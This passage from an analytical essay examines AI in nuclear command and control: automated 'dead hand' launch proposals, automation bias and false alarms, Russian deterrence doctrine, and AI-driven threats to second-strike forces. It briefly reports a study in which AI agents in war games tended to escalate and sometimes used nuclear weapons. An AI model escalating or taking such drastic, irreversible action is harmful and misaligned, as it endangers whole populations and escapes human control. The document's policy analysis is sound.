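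In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) point out that Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. In that time the United States would have to detect the attack, choose a response and send the orders, perhaps while losing the communications it needed to send them. They argue that if Russian or Chinese leaders decided that the United States could not do this in time, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter them.

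Under the proposal, the president would approve responses to different kinds of attack in advance. The AI system would detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces. This goes further than Perimeter, the Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand. By most accounts, after detecting a nuclear attack, Perimeter would check for a reply from the General Staff and, if none came, pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers.

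Lowther and McGiffin also listed three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could put missiles close to its adversaries, so that they had as little time to respond as Americans did and might agree to arms control. The two men said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever option the country chose.

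Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that warning time had hardly shrunk. He noted that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more warning. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, cannot reach inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. A submarine near the coast could hit Washington with cruise missiles, but that had been true for decades. O'Brien preferred cheaper remedies, including mobile command posts, letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government was destroyed, and mid-air refueling for the next Air Force One.

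He also thought an automated system would have to work with the worst possible data. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned the computer that mastered Go, but a Go player can see every stone on the board, whereas in a war the enemy feeds false information to some sensors and destroys others.

O'Brien did want AI for decision support. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected them in time could have warned American leaders, who were planning to bomb and invade the island.

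Lowther (2019) answered the critics in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He complained that they had ignored the other options and held AI to a standard that people do not meet. He wrote that people make mistakes under stress and in groups, and that the United States has avoided nuclear accidents through layers of checks, which an AI system would need too. This is reasonable, but human checks take time, and the system's purpose was to save time. Lowther and McGiffin had not given up the idea by March 2024, when War on the Rocks published their "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever."

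Gray and Payne would recognize the worry about whether an adversary believes the American threat. But they also wanted to save lives if deterrence failed, and a dead hand would do little to help, because it could protect Americans only by destroying enemy weapons that had not yet been launched.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

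The Lima statement was narrower than existing US policy. In 2022 the Pentagon had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the decision itself, so it would still allow software to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, imagines an extreme case in which software turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation for the leader, with no people in between. This satisfies the promise that a human will decide, but the leader knows only what the software reports. Even Lowther and McGiffin's system might satisfy it, since a president who approved the system's responses in advance could claim to have made the decision.

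The statement has no means of verification, and Russia is not a party to it. Lin doubts that any agreement on AI in nuclear forces could be verified. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect what a computer is doing, and a government could disguise its code from inspectors. The statement still has some value, because a government that has publicly accepted human control will find it a little harder to defend giving it up.

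### Sorting nuclear tasks by risk

Lin argues that the debate pays too much attention to launch decisions. AI is a way of programming computers, and nuclear forces use computers everywhere. An officer whose word processor completes a sentence is already using AI in nuclear command, and this is uncontroversial. The difficult cases are the uses between such routine tasks and ordering a launch.

He offers six tests for judging how risky a use of AI is. It is less risky if mistakes have small consequences, if businesses already do something similar, and if people have time to review the output. It also helps if they can check that output against a clear right answer, if the rest of the system works without the AI, and if an independent safeguard can limit the damage from a failure. Predicting when a missile part will wear out does well on these tests. Choosing targets at least leaves time for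 review if it is done before a war rather than during one. Recommending a course of action in a crisis does badly, partly because there is no clear right answer.

Lin's rule of thumb is that the more tests a use passes, the more sense it makes. But counting passed tests could mislead. Software that merges all early-warning data might have a commercial counterpart, a manual backup and a human reviewer, and still be a bad idea because a mistake could start a nuclear war. Lin does say the tests have no common scale, which is a reason to reject any use that fails the test about consequences.

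He also writes that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer decide whether to launch. Lowther and McGiffin came close enough to proposing this that he should have discussed their argument.

### Automation bias and false alarms

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Lin's example is the exercise data that caused the false alarm of 1979. A realistic exercise contains the sensor readings that a real attack would produce, so he thinks an AI system combining them would almost certainly have reported an attack. But an AI system that could check the satellites and radars directly, as the officers did, might have discovered the error too.

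On an ordinary day, even very accurate warning software would usually be wrong when it reported an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a real attack that day is one in a million, and that the software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million such days, it would report about 101 attacks, of which one would be real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, the same alarm would be right about ten times out of eleven. To judge whether an alarm is real, an officer therefore needs to know what is happening in the world as well as what the software reports.

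In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, worries that better software could make that kind of judgment rarer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) suggests that a military that trusted its software completely might remove the watch officers, or keep officers who no longer questioned it. The software would also have been trained on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to use.

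Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people did a monitoring task with or without a computerized aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified the planes.

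### Russia's different idea of deterrence

Luba Zatsepina (2025), of Liverpool John Moores University, argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that AI could also go wrong while working as its designers intended. The paper starts from the Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, which is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". In Western usage, a state deters by threatening to respond. The Russian concept also includes acting early to stop an adversary from doing harm, by military and non-military means, in peace as well as war.

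Suppose that Russia moves missiles out of their bases and jams some satellites during a crisis, hoping to make NATO back off. A Western program might classify these moves as the start of an attack if its designers assumed that a deterring state threatens and waits. NATO then raises its alert level, and a Russian program classifies this as preparation for the strike Russia was trying to prevent, although neither program has malfunctioned.

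This argument is close to Gray's about Soviet leaders and to the work on strategic culture that *Comparative Strategy* published in the 1980s. But Gray's remedy was defenses, while Zatsepina calls for transparency and confidence-building measures between rivals.

Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claims about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. She quotes Russian defense ministry experts who wrote in 2021 that AI should analyze the military situation and leave the final decision to officials. People also misread foreign doctrines without AI, so her case depends on AI making the problem worse, through speed, opacity or an appearance of objectivity. That seems plausible, but a well-designed program could also remind a hurried official of the Russian interpretation.

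Zatsepina is too quick to dismiss the benefits of AI. She writes that its stabilizing uses all require ideal conditions such as transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, but a government can use AI to catch its own false alarms without its rival's trust.

She also mentions a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents playing war games tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. The games were stylized, and the models are now several generations old. A newer study from King's College London also had language models make nuclear decisions in hypothetical scenarios. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that governments will not hand over such decisions, partly because an enemy could manipulate the model's inputs. Testing how a model advises a human leader would be more useful than having it play the leader.

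### Who has a reason to automate

Horowitz's main claim is that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will largely determine how dangerously it uses AI. A government that is sure some of its missiles would survive can wait while people check a warning, whereas one that expects to lose its leaders and most of its weapons in the first half hour has more reason to accept a fast but unreliable system. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted to do so. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, is also consistent with his claim. The United States, by contrast, decided to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber.

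Lowther and McGiffin doubted that the American command system would survive long enough to use its weapons, even though the United States has submarines that no adversary can reliably find. Their argument only seems to be a counterexample, because what matters is whether leaders believe they could retaliate, and submarines alone may not convince them.

Horowitz expects trust in AI to change with experience. Early enthusiasm leads people to trust a new system too much, and accidents may then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. Distrust is also risky, since officers might ignore software that correctly identified a false alarm. He recommends training, and an agreement on accidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the US-Soviet naval agreement on incidents at sea. He admits that there is too little evidence to test his theory.

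If he is right, damage limitation carries a risk that Gray and Payne did not consider. An American force able to destroy most Russian or Chinese missiles would give those governments a reason to automate, and an error in their software could kill Americans. Lowther would answer that Russia and China will adopt whatever AI gives them an advantage, whether or not the United States threatens their forces.

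### A gap in AI capability

In June 2026, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, made the strongest recent claim that AI could make a disarming strike possible. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that such strikes have been physically possible but too expensive. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos, prevent the victim from launching on warning, and intercept whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

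Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford radar satellites to spot submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads and reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He fears this would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

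Sam Winter-Levy argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence limits what a state can achieve with even a large lead in AI, because a weaker state can still threaten retaliation. Without that limit, the leading state could dominate its rivals.

Pimpale's figures make the tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, production and launch operations account for 31 to 51 percent of spending, and research, administration and sales account for the rest. If AI made the rest free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. To reach a tenth of the original cost, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by about 70 to 80 percent, and Pimpale does not assume better robots. In his missile defense example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only bring it down to $1 million,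 the price of the missile it has to stop.

Horowitz is also skeptical that an attacker could find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once. An attacker has to pass a mobile launcher's position to a weapon, and the launcher can move before the weapon arrives. Underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate. He concedes that faster progress in AI would make the danger greater, and progress has been fast. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but it took less than ten.

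### The 400 warheads again

In the earlier example, state B's first strike destroyed 80 percent of state A's 400 warheads, B's defenses stopped half of the remaining 80, and 40 arrived. If AI improves B's tracking and raises the share destroyed to 95 percent, 20 warheads survive and 10 arrive.

A believer in damage limitation sees 30 fewer nuclear explosions in B and a more credible promise to B's allies. The gain could be even larger if B's defenses stopped only half of the 80 warheads because B had 40 working interceptors, since those could now stop all 20.

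Someone who believes in mutual vulnerability looks at A's choices. A would need 1,600 warheads to land 40 again after waiting. If it launched all 400 on warning, 200 would still land, but that is now 20 times as many as if it waited, up from five times. A's leaders therefore have a much stronger reason to act within minutes and to let software judge whether the warning is real. B is safer if it starts a nuclear war, but it faces a greater risk that A will start one by mistake.

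The choice between these views depends largely on which war is more likely. Avoiding the 30 explosions matters more if the main danger is a determined aggressor attacking an ally, but if the main danger is a false alarm, it matters more that A feels secure enough to wait.

A could also undo B's gain fairly easily. If one in six of the warheads that B would otherwise destroy has moved before B's weapons arrive, the share destroyed falls to 79 percent. About 83 of A's warheads survive and 42 reach B, slightly more than before B's tracking improved.

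Decoys could do more. Suppose that A's warheads are on 400 trucks and B has 380 weapons, each of which destroys one truck. A adds 400 decoys that B's software cannot distinguish from real trucks. On average, B destroys 190 decoys and 190 real trucks, and 105 of the 210 surviving warheads arrive. B could build more weapons, but a fake truck should cost much less than a nuclear missile, so the cost comparison that Pimpale uses would favor A. A could also use AI to test its decoys against image-recognition software.

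Deception helps deter B only if B's leaders know they might be deceived. If their software counts decoys as real launchers and reports that it has found 95 percent of A's force, they may attack with unjustified confidence. Automation bias is therefore dangerous in the attacker's command system as well as the defender's.

### Threats and safeguards in 2026

A state that feared losing its forces might automate its launch decision and tell its rivals it had done so. This could make its threat more believable than a leader's word, because no leader could hesitate over the consequences. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened at least one nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some, chosen at random,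 also read that an automated system would carry out the threat.

Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. With about 50 legislators in each group, nine points is four or five people, which could easily be chance. The participants also knew that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its rivals of this without showing them the code, and would have a reason to bluff.

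Schwartz and Horowitz recommend a binding ban on automated launch, and they also recommend strengthening second-strike forces so that fewer states are tempted to automate. Payne might welcome the stronger forces, though he also argues for them as a means of striking an enemy's military targets.

The Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that these operations are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work in its use of AI, though it is adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more worried. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, it warns that the integration of AI has begun without adequate safeguards and asks every nuclear-armed state to review its systems for ways they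 could fail.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for international agreements that turn the principle of human control into working safeguards. One useful safeguard would be requiring that leaders have a source of warning that bypasses the AI system, like the direct line to the satellites and radars that officers used in 1979.
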